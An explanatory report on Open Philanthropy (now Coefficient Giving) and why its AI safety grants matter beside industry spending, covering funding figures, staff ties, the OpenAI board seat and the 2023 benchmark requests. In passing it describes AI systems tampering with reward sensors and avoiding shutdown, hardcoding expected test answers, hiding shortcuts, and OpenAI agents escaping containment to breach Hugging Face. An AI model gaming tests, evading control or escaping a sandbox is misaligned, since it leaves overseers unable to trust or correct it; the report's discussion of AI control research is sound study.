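# Open Philanthropy staff on why AI safety grants still matter beside industry spending

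## The funder, its staff and the sums on each side

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is an American organisation that researches charitable causes and recommends grants to wealthy donors. Since 2015 it has funded AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes through accident or misuse, and it is the field's largest philanthropic funder. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. AI companies spend hundreds of times more on building AI than Coefficient Giving spends on making it safe, but its staff maintain that the grants still change outcomes.

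The organisation began as a project inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a centre for the study of philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz set up the project with GiveWell instead of hiring their own foundation staff, and that they always meant other donors to use it too. For a long time few did, and the team, which took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014, worked for most of its history "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). When Coefficient Giving (2025) announced the new name, it also turned its programmes into funds that any large donor can join. Good Ventures still provides most of the money. Other donors supplied over $200 million, or roughly a fifth, of the more than $1 billion that the organisation directed in 2025 to all causes, including malaria, farm animal welfare and housing,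 according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

### The people and their ties

Seven people make most of the arguments about AI grants, and several have changed jobs since making them.

| Person | Post at Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder; chief executive, later co-chief executive | Anthropic, since January 2025 |
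| Alexander Berger | Head of global health and wellbeing; later sole chief executive | Chief executive |
| Emily Oehlsen | Head of global health and wellbeing; President by March 2025 | President, in charge of AI and biosecurity |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Program director for AI governance and policy | Still recommending AI grants in 2026 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Head of technical AI safety grants until 2024; then senior advisor | Left in 2025 |
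| Peter Favaloro | Head of technical AI safety grants from late 2024 | In that post in March 2025 |
| Jake Mendel | Grantmaker | Still recommending AI grants in 2026 |

Karnofsky has the most complicated position. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* that he works on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its own models. His wife is Anthropic's president, and was still listed as president in the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October. He once shared a home with her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and he sat on the board of the rival company OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that the founders have promised to give away most of their fortunes, which reduces the conflict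 of interest but doesn't remove it. From 2025 on, Karnofsky is an employee of an AI company and the husband of a major shareholder whenever he argues about how much safety work such companies can be trusted to do.

The others have smaller entanglements. Berger's wife joined MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers and a longtime grantee, in December 2025, as Berger disclosed in a note to his annual letter. Staff also move from the funder to the companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described leaving a senior research post to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes the organisation as a favourite of Anthropic executives and a likely main channel for the donations that would follow the company's stock market listing. That position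 gives the funder some reason to be lenient with Anthropic, though nothing in its published grants shows that it is.

There is also a simpler bias, unrelated to Anthropic. People who give grants for a living, or did so for a decade, would like to believe that grants matter, so their figures deserve more weight than their enthusiasm.

### Karnofsky's case in 2016

Open Philanthropy chose causes by three criteria: importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little attention it gets from others, especially other philanthropists) and tractability (how much a funder could help bring about progress). In 2016, Karnofsky argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI did extremely well on importance, well on neglectedness and reasonably well on tractability.

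The argument from importance depends on transformative AI, which Karnofsky (2016) defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI could qualify, for example, by doing the work of most full-time jobs that existed in 2016 at about the cost of human labour. Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that such AI would arrive by 2036. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would yield an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that the estimate would exceed 1%.

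Karnofsky based his 10% estimate more on long technical conversations with three close friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, than on surveys. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky conceded at the time that three junior researchers were not a representative sample, and that he could not publish much of what had persuaded him. In the survey he thought most useful, experts gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of human-level AI. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but he suspected that the experts had answered off the cuff.

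The estimated 10% chance that the cause would prove relevant cut its expected value tenfold, but Karnofsky judged the stakes of transformative AI to be so far above those of any American policy issue the organisation had studied that they more than made up for the cut. He expected AI to do good on balance. His rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was unlikely because people would take steps to prevent one, but he worried about how much would be lost if they failed.

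Karnofsky could argue that work on AI risks was neglected. Only a few organisations did it, and they had little contact with mainstream AI researchers. Most had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good. The only other private funder on a similar scale was Elon Musk, who had turned his attention to OpenAI. But Karnofsky also recognised that well-funded AI labs had expressed an interest in reducing the risks and might end up pursuing "essentially all relevant angles". That would make the grants superfluous, an objection that a sceptic could still raise today.

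Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation, because research on a technology decades away could easily prove useless. His reservation weakened for two reasons. If transformative AI had a real chance of arriving within 20 years, the methods of 2016 might still be in use when it came. His advisers could also name problems that researchers could already work on. One problem arises in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to behave in whatever way brings it the most reward. A capable enough system might find that the surest way to a high reward is to tamper with the sensor that measures it and then avoid being switched off. It might also pass every test before doing so. Researchers could start looking for a training method without that flaw. Even if they failed, the grants would have increased the number of technically trained people thinking about such problems, which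 he considered a goal in itself.

He doubted that he would find very large grants to make in 2016. Few projects were ready to take money, so the bet that year was mainly of senior staff time, which he described as scarcer than money. He also looked for critics, and asked 35 AI researchers to talk with him. Twenty-five agreed, and fewer of them were strong sceptics than he had expected. This is weak evidence, because several prominent people he took to be sceptics declined to talk, and he said it made him only slightly more confident.

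Open Philanthropy's 10% forecast has held up well. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen recalled in 2025 that the figure had felt very bold when it was published. By then, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that artificial general intelligence, or AI with a human's general abilities, would arrive in June 2033. The case for the grants has changed most on neglectedness. Labs had "expressed interest" in safety by 2016, and in 2026 AI companies employ people to work on it, including Karnofsky.

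### What the grants add up to

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Field-building means courses, fellowships and other support that brings people into the work. In August 2026 alone, the organisation committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant to date was $160 million, nearly the total for 2024, and went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving.

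The plan was different in March, when Berger warned in a letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 because staff might spend their time founding new organisations that could absorb more money later.

Other totals in circulation look inconsistent with these, mostly because they count different things.

| Sum | Year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $46 million or about $50 million | 2024 | Technical safety research only |
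| $168 million | 2024 | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| At least $40 million | 2025 | Planned budget of one request for proposals |
| $157 million | 2025 | Technical safety research only |
| $351 million | 2025 | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| Over $1 billion | 2025 | All causes, including global health |
| Over $1 billion | 2026, expected | Technical safety, security and field-building |

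Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, gave $40 million as the least that Open Philanthropy aimed to allocate through its 2025 request for proposals, a public call that sets out what research a funder wants and invites applications. The figure is easily misread as a year's giving. He put technical research grants for 2024 at roughly $50 million and called that pace of spending too slow. A year later he gave $46 million for 2024, presumably after a recount. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* gives an outside estimate of $63.6 million for 2024, which it attributes to the writer Stephen McAleese and describes as a broader figure.

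If the narrow totals are part of the wide ones, as their descriptions suggest, technical research received a little over a quarter of the money in 2024 and about 45% in 2025. The rest went to security, training, fellowships and career support. The wide category's description does not include policy work, so the full sum for AI may be higher.

All of these figures are commitments, and some of the grants run for more than a year. A 2026 grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, covers two years, and a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three. Grantees will probably receive less cash in 2026 than the headline figure.

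### One part in 740

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan up to about $740 billion in capital spending for 2026. Grants of $1 billion equal about 0.14% of that amount.

The grants seem to have kept up with industry spending since 2024, when the gap was probably wider. Berger and Oehlsen put worldwide capital spending on AI data centres at over $200 billion that year, about 1,200 times the $168 million in grants. That ratio is not strictly comparable with the 2026 one, which covers only four companies and includes some spending unrelated to AI.

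But a donor cannot judge from either ratio whether the next grant is worth making. Capital spending buys chips, buildings and power supply, nearly all of it to train AI systems and serve them to customers. Building more data centres does not reduce the need for safety researchers and, if anything, gives them more to worry about. The figure of "one part in 740" does not show that philanthropy is negligible, because it compares the grants with spending on the technology they are meant to make safe. It also does not show that safety work is short of money, because it leaves out the safety work that the companies pay for.

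The fairer comparison is with what the companies spend on safety, but a search found no industry-wide dollar total reliable enough to use. The closest figure is one company's estimate, which measures computing power rather than money. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic calculated that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026.

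The 6% figure covers one week at one company, which is probably not typical, since its founders left OpenAI partly over safety. It leaves out salaries, which may be the larger cost in some kinds of safety research. It is also a share of an unstated total. At 6%, a company would have to spend nearly $17 billion a year on research computing for the safety share to reach $1 billion. Some of the largest developers may spend about that much or more, in which case company safety work already rivals Coefficient Giving's grants in size. But the share at other companies may be far below 6%, and the public figures are not enough to settle the comparison.

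Even an accurate total of industry safety spending would be hard to interpret, because "safety" covers both stopping a chatbot from embarrassing its maker and finding out whether a model deceives the people who test it. Companies have commercial reasons to pay for the first kind of work. Karnofsky worried in 2016 that the labs would make the grants superfluous. Whether they do depends on how much of the second kind they pay for and whether outsiders can believe the results.

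## The case that grants buy what companies do not

AI companies will pay for safety work that protects their sales. But Berger and Oehlsen argued in *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety* (2025) that much of the most important safety work doesn't. They described preventing AI catastrophes as a public good. Everyone benefits no matter who pays, so a company that pays gets back only a small part of the value. Competition makes this worse, because a company that moves researchers from building models to securing them may fall behind its rivals. Governments could correct the shortfall, but they have been slow to respond.

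Berger and Oehlsen wrote that many people at leading AI companies feel trapped in a race they regret. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, thinks this explains almost nothing. In July 2025 he argued, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, that too many people in the race don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. A donor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because companies would spend too little on safety in either case.

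### Information, safeguards and people

Grants for information are the easiest to defend. Epoch AI, founded in 2022, publishes data on computing power and trends in AI models, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compiles data on AI investment and semiconductors. Companies have little commercial reason to produce such data for the public, and readers would have reason to distrust a company's account of its rivals. The British government and the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* have both cited Epoch, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal to donors published in October under its old name, Open Philanthropy. These citations show that people use the data, but not that it changed anyone's decisions. The same reasoning supports grants for tests of dangerous AI capabilities.

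On safeguards, the staff argue that donors pay for early research that larger institutions later take up. Their main example is Redwood Research, which pioneered AI control, the design of safety measures meant to work even when a model is actively trying to get around them. The UK AI Security Institute now does such work too. Open Philanthropy also paid two think tanks, RAND and the Center for New American Security (CNAS), to study hardware and model security, including enforcement mechanisms built into chips and ways to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with enough hardware could use to run it.

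Karnofsky has since questioned how much the work on preventing theft achieves. If ten companies have similar models and three of them become impossible to steal from, a hostile state will steal from one of the other seven. Protection against sabotage doesn't have this weakness, because three models free of hidden backdoors are much better than none. The early security research is still useful, since many of the same measures guard against both theft and sabotage. But if he is right, preventing theft will bring little benefit until nearly every leading company adopts those measures.

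In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of the closed environment meant to contain them and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI called in Redwood and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers worked at OpenAI's premises for six days, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025.

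This is better evidence than a list of citations, because a company with far more money than Redwood still wanted something Redwood had. Berger explains that philanthropy can move faster than government, and says of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". But the investigators had no power to compel access.

TNW also points out that much of the next wave of safety funding may come from shares in the companies that grantees examine. The writer Nan Ransohoff estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets, which would yield $37 billion a year if they gave away a tenth annually. If the companies' shares fell sharply, the budget for outside scrutiny would fall too. Coefficient Giving is less exposed for now because most of its money comes from a Facebook fortune.

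The grants for people have the largest numbers but the weakest evidence. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, but it selects people who already want to do this work, and some of them would have entered the field without a grant. Following the applicants who narrowly missed a place would provide a useful comparison. BlueDot Impact has trained more than 4,500 people through online courses, but that figure doesn't show how many of them changed what they do.

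Many of the people trained also join AI companies, and the 80% includes them. A sceptic could call this a recruitment subsidy for some of the richest companies in the world. Karnofsky's answer is that some safety work can only happen inside a leading company, such as finding protections cheap enough for competitors to copy. He also expects that if everyone who shares his worries left the companies, AI progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off. He may be right, but he is defending his own choice of employer. The 80% figure also doesn't distinguish people who make models safer from people whose work mostly helps the models sell.

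All of these examples come from the funder, most of them from an appeal for money, and none has a comparison group. The full record must be less flattering, because Berger gave "disappointment with the returns to our past technical AI safety spending" as one reason Open Philanthropy had been slow to spend more. The examples show that grants can produce useful things, but not how often.

### Why technical research became a better buy

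Berger's disappointment was about the past. By March 2025 he thought that returns to technical research were rising and would keep rising for several years, because AI systems had become capable enough for researchers to test specific predictions about them. In 2016, Karnofsky's advisers described a flaw in which a system pursues its reward in ways nobody intended. The flaw was mostly theoretical then, but researchers now see mild versions of it in ordinary use. For example, a model asked to write a program may write the expected answers into the code so that the program appears to work.

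Karnofsky described one remedy that seems to help somewhat. During training, developers tell the model that such shortcuts are fine and that only technical completion counts. When they deploy the model, they tell it the opposite. The idea is that training then doesn't reward the model for disobeying its instructions, so it is less likely to learn disobedience as a habit. Researchers can test whether this reduces the number of shortcuts. They can also deliberately train a model to scheme and check which methods catch it.

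Karnofsky had once been "kind of negative" on alignment research and expected little from the grants he was making for it. By July 2025 he wanted to "shovel money into it". He had listed 39 AI safety projects he was keen to see happen, and thought they were only a small part of what was available. He was more positive because, he said, people could now take on a defined task and find out whether they had succeeded. Earlier, even inside Open Philanthropy, praise for good work had often been just one person's opinion.

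A model that takes fewer visible shortcuts in these measurements may have learned to hide them. Karnofsky raised this problem himself and replied that the models of 2025 were unreliable enough that researchers could put some limits on how much they were missing, though that reply gets weaker as models improve.

Once a problem shows up in products, companies have the models, the staff and a commercial reason to fix it. For example, customers don't want programs that only appear to work. Philanthropic money probably adds more where a failure would not annoy customers, such as a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious damage, or where nobody should have to take the company's word for the result.

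Karnofsky also acknowledges that measurable progress may not lead to a good outcome. A promising technique might draw effort away from a better one, or persuade people that the problem is solved. He put the chance that any given AI project improves the very long-run future at barely above 50%. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought 60% was reasonable for some projects over a few decades, and Karnofsky mostly accepted that.

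### What another donor's dollar adds

In October 2025 Open Philanthropy argued that new donors could do even better than Good Ventures. It estimated that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to reduce climate risks in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That ratio implies $450 million to $750 million for AI. It shows that AI safety was less crowded than climate, but not that the next AI grant would do more good than the next climate grant. The comparison is already out of date, because Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more to AI in 2026 than the whole field received in 2024 by this estimate.

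The bolder claim was that the organisation could usually offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants, meaning the AI safety grants Good Ventures would make next if it had slightly more to spend. The organisation gave no calculation for the range, but it did explain why good opportunities might be left over. Good Ventures declines some grants that the staff rate highly, and some conservative groups working on AI policy may not suit it. Policy groups also need donors who fit their politics or region, as a European group is more credible with European money. Some groups refuse to take more than a certain share of their budget from any one source.

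That last reason creates an implicit match. Suppose a group accepts at most a share *s* of its budget from one donor, and Good Ventures has already reached that limit. Other donors supply the remaining 1 − *s*, so each new dollar from them lets Good Ventures add *s*/(1 − *s*) dollars. That is $1 if the limit is 50% and about $0.67 if it is 40%.

But Good Ventures could have spent the unlocked money on something else. If a dollar given to the group does *v* times as much good as a dollar in Good Ventures' marginal grant, the outside dollar and the money it unlocks together do *v*/(1 − *s*) of good. The unlocked money would have done *s*/(1 − *s*) of good in marginal grants, so the net gain from the outside dollar is (*v* − *s*)/(1 − *s*).

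| Limit on one donor's share | Unlocked by $1 | Net gain if *v* = 1 | Net gain if *v* = 2 | Net gain if *v* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | $0.50 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 40% | $0.67 | 1 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| One half | $1.00 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

If the group is no better than Good Ventures' marginal grant, the match only moves money, and each dollar from the outside donor adds one dollar's worth of good, whatever the limit. If the group is better, the match gives the donor leverage because it also shifts Good Ventures' money to a better use. With a limit of one half, the claimed range of 2 to 5 requires a group 1.5 to 3 times as good as the marginal grant. That seems possible for a strong group that cannot take more money from its main donor.

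The table assumes that the group can use a larger budget, that Good Ventures tops up its share, and that no other donor would have given the outside dollar anyway. If Good Ventures is below the limit, it can already give more without a new donor. If Good Ventures has declined a grant altogether, it won't match the outside money either, so the opportunity itself has to be 2 to 5 times as good.

Other donors can also catch Open Philanthropy's mistakes. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, an independent pool of donors' money, funded some technical research before Open Philanthropy expanded its own funding for such work. Donors who rely on Open Philanthropy's recommendations would not have provided that check.

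### Policy grants and the backlash

Policy promises the most leverage, since a small grant may influence a government that spends billions. *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (Muehlhauser, 2020) gives an example from the collapse of the Soviet Union. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force report on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons, and Carnegie's president arranged for its authors to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The senators' resulting law put hundreds of millions of dollars into securing and dismantling the arsenal. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

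Even in this case, it is hard to say how much difference the foundations made. Nunn recalled that the report had an "astounding effect" on senators, but he and Lugar were already working on a similar scheme when they heard the briefing. Muehlhauser used the case only to show that governing a technology can matter enormously, and warned that his own grants might never achieve anything comparable.

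His main difficulty was that he often couldn't tell whether a policy would help or do harm. Stricter rules in America and Europe might reduce the danger, or they might give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Muehlhauser called this sign uncertainty, and it can greatly reduce the value of a grant. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. The expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the 40% is really a 25% chance of 100 units of benefit and a 15% chance of 100 units of harm, the expected benefit drops to 10 units, at $100,000 each.

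Muehlhauser favoured grants that would be useful under many policies. He funded research into which goals were worth pursuing, scholarships and career advice, and advice to governments from groups such as CSET. He also backed a few specific aims, including better ways to establish that an advanced AI system is safe. He suspected that a good deal of work in the field, whether or not Open Philanthropy had funded it, had improved the odds of a good outcome, but presumably "by only a very small amount in each case".

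Berger called policy progress in 2024 disappointing. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to assess the risks of their models, and the Senate's forums on AI led to no meaningful legislation. An organised lobby against safety rules had appeared, and Berger admitted that he had not predicted opposition on that scale. He wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped, since the first version of the California bill seemed to have mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents. If he was right, this was an example of sign uncertainty, because advocacy for one rule had helped to organise opposition to the next.

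In July 2025, Karnofsky thought the field was putting slightly too much into policy, especially federal policy, because Washington was not very receptive. He expected any change to come largely from outside events. He was more positive about voluntary safety policies at AI companies, which he had helped METR to develop, because most of the regulation that had passed or looked likely to pass borrowed heavily from them. But he said the political climate had affected these policies too, by forcing everyone to lower their ambitions.

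A dominant donor also lets opponents trace many apparently separate groups to one fortune and dismiss them as a single campaign. Open Philanthropy's early links to effective altruism made this easier, and Berger now concedes that the movement's name has "a lot of baggage". The organisation was advising more than 20 new donors by October 2025, but this helps only partly, because critics can trace its advice as well as its money.

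Open Philanthropy's record counts against the charge that it pays for conclusions it already holds. Berger and Oehlsen point to two studies, both by groups it had funded, of whether language models could help someone make a biological weapon. One found that the models could help people with little laboratory training, and the other, from RAND, found no substantial increase in the risk of an attack. Open Philanthropy also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its own views on AI risk.

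### The seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. In return, Karnofsky joined the board and was to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy (2017) said the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on anything the money would pay for.

Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group working only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research and serious analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also hoped to learn how the field worked, meet its best researchers and make safety a more respectable career. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, so Open Philanthropy could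 have made a narrower grant instead.

The forecast about OpenAI's importance was right, but the process behind it was less reassuring. Open Philanthropy relied heavily on its technical advisers to judge which companies were most important, and two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI. Both lived with Karnofsky, Amodei's future brother-in-law. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this, but it still lacked an independent opinion.

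In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) objected within weeks that the money was too small to matter much to OpenAI. He argued that the real benefit to OpenAI was the endorsement of a leading safety funder. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy's own account partly supports him: the funder was comfortable with the grant because OpenAI had other large sources of money.

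Later critics worried more that the grant had sped up a dangerous race. If Hoffman was right about the money, the $30 million itself probably contributed little to that. The endorsement could have contributed more, by drawing talented people who cared about safety into a company that was advancing AI.

Karnofsky defended the decision to fund OpenAI in January 2023, when he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that faster AI progress was bad in itself because it left less time to prepare, but that OpenAI had also set some good precedents. He said much of the grant's purpose had been to gain a part in OpenAI's early decisions, and he didn't count it among Open Philanthropy's worse grants. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Outsiders can't answer that, because directors mostly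 exercise their influence in private.

OpenAI's board tried to use its power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Karnofsky had left the board in 2021, but the directors who dismissed Altman included Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst. Altman was back within days. After the board was reconstructed, *OpenAI the board expands* described him as "firmly back in control" and said that the new directors other than Altman had no known engagement with AI safety. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

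The board seat may still have been worth $30 million for what Karnofsky learned and the arguments he won in private. It failed as a way to control the company, because the board could not uphold its most important decision. Redwood's 2025 grant was similar in size and came with no seat at OpenAI, but it helped pay for people whom OpenAI chose to let in when its agents escaped.

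## What the 2023 and 2025 requests for proposals showed

A request for proposals is a better test of a funder than a list of its favourite grants, because the funder has to say in advance what it wants. Open Philanthropy issued two requests on AI in November 2023 and a larger one in early 2025.

Cotra (2023) announced the first two requests in *Two New Requests for Proposals*. At the time, some experts expected AI to outperform human professionals at virtually every task within decades, while others expected it to have a modest effect before reaching fundamental limits. Cotra wanted evidence that could narrow their disagreement.

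### Benchmarks that could change a sceptic's mind

The first request was for benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, that measure what AI agents can do. An agent combines a language model with a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as running code or using a web browser, and returns the results to the model. A capable agent could carry out an identity theft that a chatbot could only give advice on.

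Most benchmarks of the time tested whether a chatbot could answer self-contained questions. The few benchmarks for agents mostly used games or simple web tasks, and even a perfect score on those would not show how close an agent was to doing an engineer's job. Open Philanthropy pointed to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which experts who disagreed about the danger of AI made the same forecasts of scores on two well-known benchmarks, so the scores couldn't settle their disagreement.

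Open Philanthropy therefore looked for three properties, which it called the "three Cs":

- **Construct validity.** The test should measure what it is meant to measure, which here was the effect agents would soon have on the real world. Tasks from real professions had an advantage, and games faced a higher bar.
- **Consequential tasks.** The hardest tasks should take a human expert at least a few hours, and an agent that could do them should obviously matter. An extreme example came from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, who proposed telling an AI to make a million dollars.
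- **A continuous scale.** Scores should rise gradually as agents improve, so that the benchmark gives some warning. Partial credit and a range of easier tasks might help, but Open Philanthropy admitted that it wasn't sure how to achieve this.

The slides for Open Philanthropy's webinar *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs* describe low cost and objective grading as desirable but not essential in a benchmark. Open Philanthropy ruled out projects to build better agents. It also ruled out tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, because it wanted to know how well an agent performs when it doesn't refuse.

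The second request, *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems built from LLMs*, covered almost any other evidence about the effects of language models. It suggested randomised trials of whether AI makes workers more productive, polls of users, interviews with people who deploy agents, and expert forecasts. Open Philanthropy warned that it would probably reject more of these proposals because they would vary more in how well they served its aims.

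### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy closed the second request in May 2024 after awarding $2 million in grants, though Cotra later put the total at $2–3 million. One grant funded a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects. Open Philanthropy closed the benchmark request that July after awarding $25 million.

Four grants for tests of hacking by language models made up $7.5 million, or 30%, of the $25 million. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark* records the largest, $2,937,000 for a project under the computer scientist Percy Liang. The other three were $2,077,350 for the work described in *New York University LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*, $1,721,079 for *University of Maryland LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* and $800,000 for *University of Illinois Foundation LLM Hacking Benchmarks*.

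Other grants paid for tests of whether agents could speed up AI research itself. Open Philanthropy's *Algorithmic Research Group Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking 2024* (2024) records $1,052,500 for one such project, and *Princeton University AI R&D Benchmark* records $863,143 for another under Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan is a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, so he was a sensible choice for a funder that wanted results that sceptics would believe.

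The Stanford grant probably helped pay for Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that a team including Liang published in August 2024. The university, subject and senior researcher all match, but Open Philanthropy's record of the grant doesn't name Cybench. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2024) dates the award to July 2024, a month before Cybench appeared. If the grant did fund Cybench, either Open Philanthropy decided to make it well before the official date or the team did most of the work before it had the grant.

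In 2023, Open Philanthropy asked for difficult benchmarks, but what counted as difficult soon changed. By early 2025, it wrote that the best agents could match experts on some realistic tasks that take humans a few hours. A benchmark whose hardest task takes humans three hours can show that agents have reached that level, but it can't measure how far they have passed it.

### Depth against volume

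Cotra joined Open Philanthropy in 2016 but led no grants until late 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its foundation left hundreds of people without money it had promised them. In about six weeks she made some 50 emergency grants. In 2025, when she was a senior advisor at Open Philanthropy, she told 80,000 Hours that she had liked parts of the work but could never look into anything in depth.

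She had the same complaint about the organisation's earlier technical grants. She said most decisions between 2015 and 2022 had depended on whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. She wanted Open Philanthropy to be able to explain which problem a line of research addressed, why it might succeed and what success would mean. If a critic said that research into the inner workings of AI models had achieved little in four years, she wanted the organisation to have a better answer than that funders should support a range of things.

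Forming such views takes months, and little money goes out in the meantime. The grantmaker may also end up about as uncertain as before and decide to spread the money around anyway. Cotra had some sympathy with this objection, but in her experience this work changed the details of decisions, which could matter a lot. It let her work with researchers on the version of an idea that best served her goals, instead of only saying yes or no to the version they sent.

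She eventually compromised. For renewals and people who approached Open Philanthropy directly, she relied on the applicant's aims and record and tried to decide quickly. She saved deep study for the benchmark request, which she called by far the narrowest and most deeply justified technical request Open Philanthropy had made up to then.

Cotra was "pretty happy" with the result, but she conceded that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much across ten areas with far less effort. If so, the benchmark grants had to do about twice as much good per dollar to match that, though Open Philanthropy could still give the unspent money later.

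She judged the wider attempt to run the programme this way "not a wild success". Karnofsky, the manager who used to argue with her about the substance, had left. The remaining leaders knew less about AI and had doubts about her approach, but they let her try it. She found it hard to hire people for an idea she hadn't fully worked out, and she suspected she would have got through the benchmark grants faster alone. She has since moved to METR. The episode is a poor test of whether depth is worthwhile, because one overstretched person tried it for about a year.

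### Did the benchmarks speed up AI?

Cotra expected the benchmark grants to bring superhuman AI sooner. Developers can use a good test to find where their agents fail, and investors may learn from it what agents can already do. She thought the benefits outweighed this harm, because the results could convince people that powerful AI was close, if it was, and could support rules that tighten as AI becomes more capable.

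Before the launch, Cotra checked whether others in the field agreed. She worried about the unilateralist's curse, in which many people could take a risky step and the most optimistic one takes it, even though most of the others think it harmful. Her *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023) went to 47 senior people who worked full-time on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed, supporters would still have been a narrow majority.

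Cotra picked the sample herself, and the respondents included her colleague Muehlhauser and her husband, Paul Christiano. She barred the evaluation team at Christiano's organisation, which later became METR, from applying. She also asked respondents to ignore what else she could do with the time and money. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the strongest supporters, thought there was about a 50% chance that she had something better to do with her time.

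Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who answered "no idea", raised a different problem. He thought such tests had a good chance of creating a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for responding if they revealed dangerous abilities. Better measurement doesn't solve that problem. Warnings are of little use if nobody acts on them, so the failure of American AI legislation in 2024 gives his worry some support.

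Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, leaned positive but said it depended on how much agent development the grants would pay for. A $547,452 grant to Carnegie Mellon University illustrates his concern. It funded a benchmark of web-based office work under Graham Neubig, who had also co-founded a company that builds an open-source software agent. Max Nadeau, who worked with Cotra at Open Philanthropy, had told applicants at the webinar that they would need to put some effort into building capable agents, if only to see what existing models could do, though he expected most of the effort to go into measurement.

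According to the slides, researchers could sometimes keep a risky benchmark private. That would limit the harm, but a private test would also do less to help sceptics and believers agree. A better reason to doubt that the grants sped up AI much is that companies were already building agents and had to test them somehow. For the same reason, the grants deserve less credit, at least for benchmarks of commercially useful work.

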